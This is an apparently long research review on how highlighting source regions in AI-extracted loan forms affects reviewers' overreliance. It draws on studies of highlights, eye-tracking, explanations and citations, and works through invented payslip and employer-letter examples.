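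Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat the effect as a shift in criterion, so we can add such a shift to the loan example. Suppose, for illustration, that rare errors move both groups of reviewers another half a standard deviation towards accepting. Reviewers would then accept about 13 of the 20 wrong values with highlights and 9.3 without, and would query 64 correct values with highlights and 95 without. Highlights would now be the worse choice if a missed error did more harm than about 8.5 false queries, because reviewers who query few values anyway have fewer false queries left to avoid.

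This assumes that rare errors affect both groups equally, which nobody has tested with source links. Comparing a number with a highlighted box is also different from searching an X-ray. Still, the example shows that the students' results probably understate how many wrong values reviewers would accept in ordinary work, with or without highlights.

### Good, useless and misleading highlights

Nguyen and colleagues used whatever highlights the models produced and didn't compare good ones with bad ones. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in an earlier and much larger study, *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. They paid online workers to classify texts with or without highlighted passages. Some workers read abstracts of research papers and decided whether a study involved older adults, or whether it involved technology for online social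 interaction. Others read Amazon reviews and decided whether the product was a book.

The highlights in the main experiment came from other workers, who had marked the text that supported their own decisions. Two researchers graded these highlights. "Good" ones contained enough information for the right decision, "suboptimal" ones could help although better passages existed, "neutral" ones gave no relevant information, and "bad" ones could lead a reader to the wrong decision. Different groups of workers saw useful highlights (good or suboptimal) on all, two thirds, one third or none of their documents. Another group saw a combination of everyone's highlights, and another saw plain text.

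The first experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers. No kind of highlighting made workers significantly more accurate than plain text did. When all the highlights were useful, median accuracy on the older-adults question was 78%, compared with 67% for plain text, but the difference could have been due to chance. On the other two questions, median accuracy was the same with highlights as with plain text, at 67% on one and 94% on the other.

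Useful highlights saved time on two of the three questions. A second experiment used long abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights. Highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.43 seconds to 13.09, when workers had six abstracts on a page, and by 34%, from 31.45 seconds to 20.65, when they had more but shorter pages. Median accuracy was 67% in every group.

Ramírez and colleagues point out a flaw in that comparison. Of the workers offered the six-abstract pages, 41% accepted the task when it had highlights, but only 23% did when it had none. The few who accepted the version without highlights may have been more committed, which could have hidden an improvement in accuracy that the highlights produced.

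Bad highlights clearly made answers worse. The table shows F1 scores (precision and recall combined, on a scale from 0 to 1) for the question about technology. The score with plain text was 0.717.

| Documents with useful highlights | F1, bad highlights | F1, neutral highlights | F1, good highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.700 | – |
| One third | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.731 |
| Two thirds | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.725 |
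| All | – | – | 0.744 |

Irrelevant highlights had little effect, while misleading ones lowered the score to between 0.178 and 0.551. If the same is true of loan forms, reviewers could ignore a box on an empty margin. A box around the gross pay on a payslip would be more dangerous if a letter elsewhere had changed the salary, because it would give reviewers a plausible reason to accept the wrong income.

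The comparison with plain text probably exaggerates the harm from bad highlights somewhat. The plain-text score of 0.717 covers all the documents, while the low scores cover only those with bad highlights. Some of those documents may have been confusing to begin with, which could be why the people who marked them chose misleading passages.

Highlights that were never useful sometimes did less harm than a mixture of useful and useless ones. On the Amazon reviews, workers who saw useful highlights on one third of the documents were significantly less accurate than every other group, including workers whose highlights were never useful. They were also slower than that last group. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them and read the rest of the text. Workers who see a mixture can't ignore every highlight and have to decide whether to trust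 each one.

This could be a problem for a lender, because extraction software doesn't fail often enough for reviewers to learn to ignore its boxes. However, the results don't show that bad highlights become more harmful as the software becomes more reliable. In the table, they did less harm when two thirds of the documents had useful highlights than when one third did. Useless highlights could also do harm when workers saw no other kind. On the technology question, these workers were significantly less accurate than those who saw only useful highlights.

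Workers with highlights also made fewer mistakes as they went through the task, while those with plain text showed no significant improvement. But each worker in the first experiment judged at most 18 documents. A reviewer who uses the same screen for months might learn where its boxes tend to be wrong, or might stop checking them, and a task this short can't show either effect.

A third experiment, with 8,129 judgements, used highlights generated by software. Depending on the program and the question, only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, and none of the programs made workers more accurate than plain text did. One program, which looked for passages that answered the question, returned a passage even when the abstract had nothing to do with the topic, and Ramírez and colleagues found that such passages could be misleading. Although these programs predate modern language models, software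 that has to return a source region for every field could make the same mistake. If a payslip shows no bonus, the software might highlight the nearest amount that looks like one.

### When the evidence contradicts the value

Two newer experiments had better results, and the differences help explain when highlights are risky. The first, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested several ways of presenting the reasoning behind answers to maths problems. The version closest to highlighting used matching colours for the same quantities, listed the key facts beside the problem and showed one step at a time. Students using it correctly judged 80.6% of the answers, compared with 73.5% for plain text.

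On its own, this could mean only that students had become more suspicious. Nine of every ten answers in the experiment were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. But students also had to identify the step containing the mistake, and they scored 79.3% on this with the coloured version and 66.1% with plain text, which suggests the first group was better at finding errors. The colours may not be the cause, because the students also saw the steps separately and had no time limit. Having to point to a mistake may also have kept them from skimming, though this applied to the plain-text group as well.

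The second experiment is closer to form filling. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check details, such as where a study took place, that AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, while another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the field and its extracted value.

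People who saw the three selected paragraphs decided faster than those who saw the full article (33.0 seconds per decision, compared with 45.8) and accepted fewer values (64.7%, compared with 71.5%). Based on these acceptance rates, overall accuracy (83.1% and 85.7%) and the 30% error rate, they accepted roughly 19% of the wrong values, compared with 26% for the full-article group. So selected evidence made people more cautious here, while highlights made the 63 students less cautious. A third group, which saw explanations written by a language model, accepted about 60% of the wrong values by the same calculation.

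The kind of error probably accounts for much of this difference. Irons and colleagues had a language model invent the wrong values, for example by placing a Scottish study in Alberta. When software searches the article for the paragraphs closest to "Alberta, Canada", it can only return paragraphs that don't mention Alberta, so the reader sees that the evidence doesn't fit. In the football question, however, both highlighted kicks really were in the passage, and this partial evidence agreed with the wrong answer.

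Invented values on a loan form resemble the Alberta example. Selection and context errors are closer to the football question, because the highlighted box shows the reviewer real text that appears to support the wrong income.

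## Do reviewers still read the rest of the document?

A reviewer may accept a wrong value because they never read the text that contradicts it. In a loan file, that text can be at three distances from the highlighted box.

| Distance | What the reviewer would need to read | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same line | The label beside the number | Net pay entered as gross pay |
| Same page | The pay period, elsewhere on the payslip | Four weeks' pay entered as a month's |
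| Another page | The employer's letter on page 3 | The old salary entered after a pay cut |

Most of the eye-tracking evidence is about the same page. The evidence on labels and on other pages is less direct.

### How a box can cut reading short

People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so they take in a page through a series of short pauses, called fixations. Das, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting Focus with HCEye*, describe two influences on where people look: the viewer's purpose, such as finding the salary, and whatever stands out from its surroundings, such as movement or a patch of colour. A coloured box on a grey payslip stands out, so it attracts the eye before the reviewer has read anything, an effect called visual cueing.

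A box can also lead a reviewer to stop searching too early. Someone looking for the income may stop at the first plausible number, so if the box is on the old salary, they have no obvious reason to turn the page. Radiologists call a similar problem "satisfaction of search", where finding one abnormality in a scan makes them more likely to miss another.

Highlighting doesn't always make people stop looking early. In a drone-monitoring task in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (2024), highlights made people look at the important item sooner, but not for longer or more often. They also had to track all the other drones, which gave them a reason to look away again. A reviewer told only to confirm the income doesn't have that reason to look elsewhere.

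### The label beside the box

A reviewer will probably see a label right next to the number. If the labels run down the left of the payslip and the amounts down the right, the reviewer has to look separately to read the label. None of the eye-tracking studies here measured whether reviewers do this.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest evidence. In this study, 18 clinicians marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each one to an entry in a medical vocabulary. In the second part, most of the clinicians received notes in which software had already boxed many terms and proposed an entry for each. They could accept, change or delete these suggestions. The other clinicians worked without them.

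Some clinicians accepted proposals that the next word in the text contradicted. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software proposed "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, and none of them clicked to open the definition.

Clinicians with suggestions also often failed to mark terms of more than one word. They marked a median of 31% of the compound terms that the software hadn't suggested, compared with 64% for clinicians without suggestions. For example, everyone without suggestions marked "decompensated CHF", a worsening of heart failure, but only half of those with suggestions did. The software had probably boxed "CHF" alone, since it suggested only exact matches with the vocabulary. The clinicians may have seen "decompensated" and decided that the existing box was good enough, rather than overlooking the word.

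A similar lapse on a loan form could lead a reviewer to accept 3,187.50 as gross pay, even with the word "net" a few centimetres away. But loan reviewers know the words "net" and "gross", and they have far fewer fields to check than there are terms in a medical note. Of the three distances, I expect a box to do the least harm at this one, provided that the screen shows the whole line.

### The rest of the page

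Das and colleagues tracked the eyes of 27 people as they looked at 150 web pages for five seconds each. On some pages, the researchers put a yellow box with a red border around an item that earlier viewers had rarely looked at. People spent longer on the boxed item than on anything else, including eye-catching pictures and titles, and explored less of the page.

Sometimes people also had to count aloud, in twos or backwards in sevens. Counting reduced the number of areas they explored and made permanent boxes less noticeable, but a box that appeared after three seconds still caught their attention. Highlights on review screens are more like the delayed box, because they appear when the reviewer selects a field.

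The people in the previous study had nothing to check, and the researchers had told them to browse naturally. Huth, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*, instead gave readers a reason to pay attention to all of the text. Twelve people read short articles about animals for as long as they liked and then answered a question from memory. About half of the facts in each article were highlighted in grey in one version but not in another.

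Highlighting facts raised the share of reading time people spent on them from 10.2% to 19.8%. Total reading time hardly changed, at 54.4 seconds without highlights and 51.7 with them. Multiplying these averages gives about 49 seconds on the rest of the text without highlights and 41 with them. So people still read the unmarked text, but for roughly 15% less time.

Accuracy was 43% without highlights and 40% with them. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of 11. Readers also felt more rushed when the text had highlights, although they had no time limit.

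Earlier research fits this pattern. Huth and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Chi, Gumbrecht and Hong in which about half of all fixations fell on highlighted areas. Highlights drew attention whether or not the text was important. Huth and colleagues also cite work by Yeari and colleagues, in which readers looked at important words even without highlights. A reviewer who knows that the pay period matters may therefore look for it even if it isn't highlighted.

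Reading less of a page does more harm when the highlights are in the wrong places. According to an abstract quoted in Undernews' *Great Moments in Research* (2010), Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez confirmed that inappropriate highlights can impair comprehension. Their article's title says such highlights also harm "metacognitive accuracy", or how well readers judge their own understanding. *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, by Dodson, Freund and Kopak, reports that irrelevant highlights reduced comprehension among readers with one particular cognitive style. Both studies tested understanding of a passage, which is harder than finding a pay period.

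Levy and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether people still find things that the software left unmarked. Among terms with no suggestion, clinicians marked a median of 58% if the software had filled in other terms and 74% if it hadn't. This comparison between groups is weak because only three clinicians worked without suggestions in this part of the study. Levy and colleagues also compared clinicians with their own earlier work, before any had suggestions. Those who later received suggestions marked 12% fewer of the comparable terms on average, while those who didn't marked 4% more.

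The clinicians didn't notice the change. All of them believed the suggestions made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One "made sure to double check" for unmarked parts, but went from finding 63% of these terms to finding 37%. Another said the suggestions "freed up mental bandwidth" for the unmarked text, and went from 63% to 62%.

The suggestions still helped overall. The software suggested about 76 of every 100 terms that belonged in the notes. Clinicians accepted nearly all of the correct suggestions, while those working without suggestions found about 89% of the same terms. If all 76 suggestions were correct, clinicians would gain about 8 terms. They would lose about 4 of the other 24, because the share they found fell from 74% without suggestions to 58% with them. This estimate treats medians as averages, but it agrees with the slightly higher total that Levy and colleagues report.

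A lender might not want the same trade-off, because the software had already found the 8 extra terms and only a person could have added the 4 lost ones. On a loan form, the lost items would be ones the software never extracted, such as a second job.

Computer marks have a similar drawback when people search images for objects. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe reported in 2012 that people who saw the marks looked at less of each image than people who didn't. In one of the two experiments, those who saw the marks also missed more of the targets that the computer hadn't marked.

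A mark doesn't necessarily make people hurry. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a study in which computer marks on colon scans drew readers' eyes to polyps sooner, but the readers spent more time on the scans. Some of that time may have gone on checking the marks themselves.

A reviewer who read all of page 1 still wouldn't correct the income in the loan file, because the year-to-date figure is also based on the old salary and would make 4,250.00 look more convincing.

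### The letter on page 3

Eye-tracking on a single page can't show whether someone will turn to another page. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It describes a test on judges' remarks from murder cases, with documents of 500 to 14,000 words. Five automated methods searched each document and proposed values, such as whether the killing was premeditated. An annotator checked each proposal against a snippet of the text and could open a window showing more of the text.

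When each method proposed one snippet, checking took an average of 102 seconds per document, regardless of the document's length. Reading the longest document at 250 words a minute would take 56 minutes, so the annotator clearly wasn't reading the rest. This wasn't a lapse, since the annotator was one of the tool's developers and the tool was meant partly to spare people from reading disturbing material. But it shows that checking a long document from snippets can leave most of it unread.

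The annotator confirmed a wrong value in only 5 of 260 cases. In one, the annotator chose "not premeditated" based on a snippet in which the judge could not find "a lack of premeditation" that would count in the defendant's favour. According to a fuller passage elsewhere, the judge hadn't found significant planning either, which left the question open. The employer's letter would change the meaning of the payslip in a similar way.

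Missing information was much more common. With one snippet per method, the annotator recovered an average of 56% of the information in the documents. With up to three, the average rose to 78%, but checking took 227 seconds. Butcher and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to the software failing to retrieve relevant text. If the software in the loan example retrieves only the payslip, a reviewer who reads only the boxed text will miss the letter, however carefully they read.

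Irons and colleagues found some signs that having the full text matters more when an answer depends on several parts of it. For short facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with three selected paragraphs and with the full article. For lists and summaries, they did somewhat better with the full article, although the difference could have been due to chance. Gross monthly income looks like a short fact on the form, but in this file it depends on two pages. The people given only the paragraphs couldn't open the rest of the article, so the experiment can't show whether they would have.

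People often don't open sources when nothing requires them to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), the highest rates for any chatbot were about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

People can be much more likely to open sources when checking is the task and the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Each claim came with two documents that opened inside the task window. About two-thirds of participants opened all the documents, and almost all opened at least one per claim. In an earlier study the paper cites, people clicked on external sources only 22–28% of the time.

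That is encouraging for a three-page loan file, where thumbnails could put the letter one click away. But Warren and colleagues' participants knew that both documents concerned the claim. A reviewer can't tell from a box on the payslip that page 3 concerns the income, and in a 600-page file they can't open everything for every field.

### What reviewers would read without the box

It would be unfair to compare a reviewer who follows links with one who reads every page, because reviewers without links may also skip text. Butcher and colleagues' manual annotators took longer on longer documents, roughly in proportion to the number of words, which suggests that they read most of the text, but a loan reviewer with a queue of work may read less. Lin and colleagues' participants, for instance, often turned to keyword searches when they had no useful evidence to follow.

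The harm from the box is therefore

extra missed letters = share of reviewers who read the letter without the box − share who read it with the box

If only 20% of reviewers would read the letter when no box is shown, the box can cause at most 20 extra misses per 100 files.

Unaided reviewers sometimes find the letter by accident. Suppose a careless reviewer leafs through the file from the front and stops at the first salary. In the order given, the payslip comes first, so the reviewer misses the letter, as would someone following the box. If the letter comes first, the reviewer finds 3,400.00. If both orders are equally likely, this reviewer finds the right salary half the time, while one who follows the box to the payslip and stops never finds it.

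Keyword search removes much of this luck. A search for the exact words "gross pay" would find the payslip but miss a letter that says "gross monthly pay". By contrast, a reviewer who always reads letters from employers would find the pay cut with or without the box. The link does the most harm to reviewers who would otherwise have come across the letter while looking for something else, and no study here measures how many loan reviewers would have done so.

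### What would show that links free time for context

If reviewers use the time links save them to read more of the file, they should spend longer on unmarked text and catch more of the errors it reveals.

The share of time spent on context would be a misleading measure of how much reviewers read. In the earlier example, where a link cuts a check from 30 seconds to 10 by removing the search, the share spent on the label and pay period rises from 23% to 70%, although the reviewer still reads them for only 7 seconds. If the check instead takes 18 seconds, with 15 spent on context, the reviewer has used 8 of the 20 saved seconds to read more.

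Reviewers' own accounts wouldn't reliably show whether they read the rest of the document, as the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study illustrate. A log of opened pages would be better evidence, since a reviewer who never opened page 3 can't have read the letter on it. But a reviewer can open a page without reading it, so the test also needs files with known context errors and omissions.

Levy and colleagues' results count against the idea that suggestions free people to find what the software missed, but the suggestions in their study may not have saved much time. Clinicians took a median of 5 seconds to choose an entry when they had a correct suggestion and 7 seconds when they had no suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they took about 5 seconds longer than clinicians who had none. Over the 449 terms in the notes, the net saving comes to less than four minutes, not counting any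 time saved in finding the terms. A source link in a long loan file could save far more time.

A fair test would also have to cover the whole file, because a reviewer might confirm ten linked fields quickly and then use the time saved to read all the letters together. Timing each field separately would miss that later reading and make the reviewer look hasty.

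## When does visible evidence reduce overreliance on AI, and when does it increase it?

Reviewers who don't read the rest of a file have only the highlighted evidence to go on. In experiments, such evidence has sometimes increased overreliance and sometimes reduced it. Students who saw highlighted reasoning accepted more wrong answers, while people who saw selected paragraphs from science articles accepted fewer. Researchers studying AI advice more widely have found the same split and explained it in two ways. The pessimistic explanation is that any visible reason makes people readier to accept an answer, right or wrong. The optimistic one is that people check an answer when checking takes little enough effort, so evidence that makes checking easier should reduce overreliance.

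In this research, "explanation" means almost anything an AI system shows to support its answer, such as highlighted words, a path drawn on a map or a written argument. A source region therefore counts as an explanation.

### Explanations that made people agree

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

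Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For exam questions, it was a short argument written by a person. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and had about 100 in each condition after a screening test. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

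On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

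One of the reviews opened with praise but ended negatively, and the AI called it positive. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a person who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there and miss the ending. About three in ten of the participants who mentioned using the highlights said they used them to read faster.

The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights did about 5 percentage points better than those who saw only the confidence score. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and participants found out after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to rely on the AI less. A loan reviewer who hears about a wrong income months later, if at all, has little chance to learn this.

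### Checking as a cost

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that results like these come from tasks where an explanation saves little effort. A short review is easy to read without one, and following an argument about an exam question can be as hard as answering it. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

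Five studies with 731 participants tested this using mazes. People had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions, they also saw the AI's path to its chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

| Change to the task | Effect on acceptance of wrong exits |
|---|---|
| Drawing the path on a small or medium maze | No clear change |
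| Drawing the path on a large maze (50 × 50 squares) | Fell |
| Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it | Rose, to about the level with no path |
| Colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
| Raising the bonus per correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50 | Fell |

For large mazes, the published estimate of the effect is 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this is a difference in log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about six times as high without the drawn path (interval about 2 to 16).

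In the last study, people could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one that also included the path. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to measure how much people would give up for the path. They gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one. People therefore seem to value an explanation for the effort it saves, which supports the idea that they weigh effort when deciding whether to check.

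A simplified version of that decision is to check a value if

chance that it is wrong × cost to the reviewer of missing the error > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of the values on a form are wrong, and each missed error leads to 15 minutes of rework for the reviewer. If a check always catches the error, it saves an average of 18 seconds of rework per value (2% × 900 seconds). In the earlier example, a full check of one value took 30 seconds without a source link and 10 seconds with one. A reviewer who wants to save time would skip the 30-second check and do the 10-second one, so the link would reduce overreliance.

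The same reasoning implies that reviewers will check less as software improves. If only 0.5% of values are wrong, a check saves 4.5 seconds on average, so even a 10-second check isn't worthwhile. Reviewers also weigh the consequences to themselves. A wrong income may cost the lender thousands, but if nobody traces the error back to the reviewer, the reviewer has little reason to spend longer checking. This reasoning can describe what people do even if they don't consciously do the arithmetic.

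Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their maze studies: they deliberately used "perfect" explanations, so every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. They didn't test highlights that mark only part of the relevant evidence, and they trained participants on the AI's paths beforehand, with feedback. A box around the old salary on a payslip contains nothing like a maze wall to show the reviewer that the value is wrong.

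### Evidence that lets a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a rule that covers both sets of results: an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached the answer.

They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. The check may work in only one direction, since finding that a path crosses a wall rules out that path but not other routes.

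Whether a highlight is enough to verify an answer depends on the question. A highlighted phrase in a trusted biography can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. But to check whether a film review is positive, a reader needs to see the whole review, because a reviewer who praises the special effects in the highlighted passage may go on to call the film terrible.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, including those of Bansal and Vasconcelos and their colleagues, and check whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team did better. In three others, the team also did better, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed, because the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect without them. In the remaining 21, the explanation didn't allow verification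 and the team didn't do better.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing any results. Under the rule, a partial explanation can also help if it makes checking easy enough.

One of Fok and Weld's untested predictions is especially relevant to a loan file. It concerns a maze with three exits, where a person has to decide which exit has the shortest route from the start. The AI names an exit and draws the route to it. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because the person still has to find the other two routes to compare them. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each of the three exits would help. In the invented loan file, a box around the payslip's gross pay is like the single route, because the reviewer also needs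 to see the salary in the employer's letter.

Fok and Weld also object to treating every accepted error as a failure by the person. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. A count of accepted errors therefore doesn't show whether reviewers were careless or relied on the AI reasonably.

### Persuasive text and links to sources

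Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were false. Some workers saw no evidence, some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw a verdict and short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs.

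| | No evidence | Wikipedia paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy where the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

The explanations were also faster to use, at about 1 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanations followed it 65% of the time and did worse than with no evidence. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the retrieved passages, even though the quotes or the reasoning were sometimes wrong. A company that looked only at speed and overall accuracy would choose the explanations and miss this overreliance.

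Part of this effect may have come from the verdict itself, because people who saw only the paragraphs didn't know what the AI had concluded. A review screen always shows the AI's conclusion, since the field is already filled in, so the group that saw both the paragraphs and the explanation is a closer comparison. Si and colleagues found that this group relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw the explanation alone, but was no more accurate overall than people who saw just the paragraphs. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and its verdicts were right only 78% of the time. Current models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be at least as persuasive.

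A larger experiment separated the effects of written explanations from those of source links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

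| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as the pessimistic account predicts. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. People with sources still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were unusually hard because Kim and colleagues had picked ones that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The sources were real pages that mostly contained accurate information, so a reader who opened one could find evidence against a wrong answer.

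Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve questions had such contradictions, so the difference could partly reflect those particular questions. But it fits the maze results, in which people rejected wrong answers more often when the mistake was visible in the evidence.

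### How often people open a source

Links can help only if people use them, and 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that included sources.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. Because they chose to open it, they may simply have been more careful. Most of them still answered incorrectly.

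Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found even less checking when people asked their own questions. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

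Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily have been due to chance. Random citations lowered trust by about 0.27 points compared with relevant ones, which cancelled most of the 0.39-point gain from having citations. People therefore noticed to some extent when citations were random, though apparently seldom by checking them. They checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and a "check" meant hovering over a citation to see the web address. The study doesn't show how many people opened the page.

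People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted, which is the explanation Ding and colleagues prefer. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. The study measured trust but didn't record whether trusting an answer was a mistake.

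People who have to reach a verdict can be more diligent. In the fact-checking study, about two-thirds opened every document. A review screen shows the source region automatically, so the low opening rates are more relevant to the employer's letter on page 3, which takes an extra click to open.

### Less trust without more correction

In an experiment reported in *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to improve drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. The researchers could question the model as they worked. In the ordinary version of the screen, which was much like a source-linked form, clicking a highlighted sentence in the model's answer showed the matching text from a paper. The PaperTrail version split the answers and the papers into separate claims, matched them, and marked unsupported claims in an answer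 and claims from the papers that the answer had left out.

PaperTrail lowered the researchers' trust in the model, which averaged 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 with the ordinary screen. But they did not edit the drafts significantly more. On a measure where 1 means an unedited draft, they scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this gap to effort. Participants had about 20 minutes for each draft, and the extra information cluttered the screen. On the cost-benefit account, PaperTrail may have made doubtful claims easier to notice but no easier to rewrite. Correcting an income field is much easier than rewriting a paragraph, so a loan reviewer who spotted an error would probably fix it.

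The edit measure also doesn't distinguish good reliance from bad, because a researcher who checked a sentence, found it correct and left it alone would score the same as one who never checked it. With 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate change in editing. Still, the result is a reason not to treat lower trust as evidence of better checking.

### One box, two costs

The results for wrong answers make more sense when sorted by what people could see in the evidence.

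| Evidence for a wrong answer | Example | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a visible fault | Path through a wall, in a large maze | Fell |
| Didn't mention the answer | Paragraphs about a Scottish study for the value "Alberta" | Fell |
| Could contradict the answer if people read it | Kim and colleagues' sources | Fell |
| Supported the answer but was incomplete | Praise at the start of a bad review | Rose |
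| Argued for the answer | GPT-3.5's explanations | Rose |

Highlighting the source region can reduce or increase overreliance, depending on the error. A reviewer can easily spot a misread digit in the highlighted text, but may miss a pay cut mentioned elsewhere in the document if they read only the highlight.

A link therefore makes it almost effortless to check whether a value matches the highlighted box, but barely makes it easier to check whether it is the right value for the field. For a narrowly defined field, the label beside the number would nearly settle the second question, as the biography does for Einstein's birthplace, but the right value for "gross monthly income" depends on the whole file.

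Dividing the earlier 18-second example into steps shows how this could affect a reviewer's choices. As before, 2% of values are wrong and the reviewer loses 15 minutes for each missed error. The error rates and times are invented.

| Step | Share of values with an error it would catch | Average time it saves the reviewer | Time it takes without a link | Time it takes with a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
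| Find the number and compare the digits | 0.5% | 4.5 seconds | 23 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Read the label and pay period | 0.5% | 4.5 seconds | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Look through the other pages | 1% | 9 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

Without a link, no step or combination of steps is worth this reviewer's time, so the reviewer accepts everything and misses all 20 errors in 1,000 values. With a link, only comparing the digits becomes worthwhile, and the reviewer misses 15 errors. The link reduces overreliance, as expected on the optimistic account, but only for misread digits.

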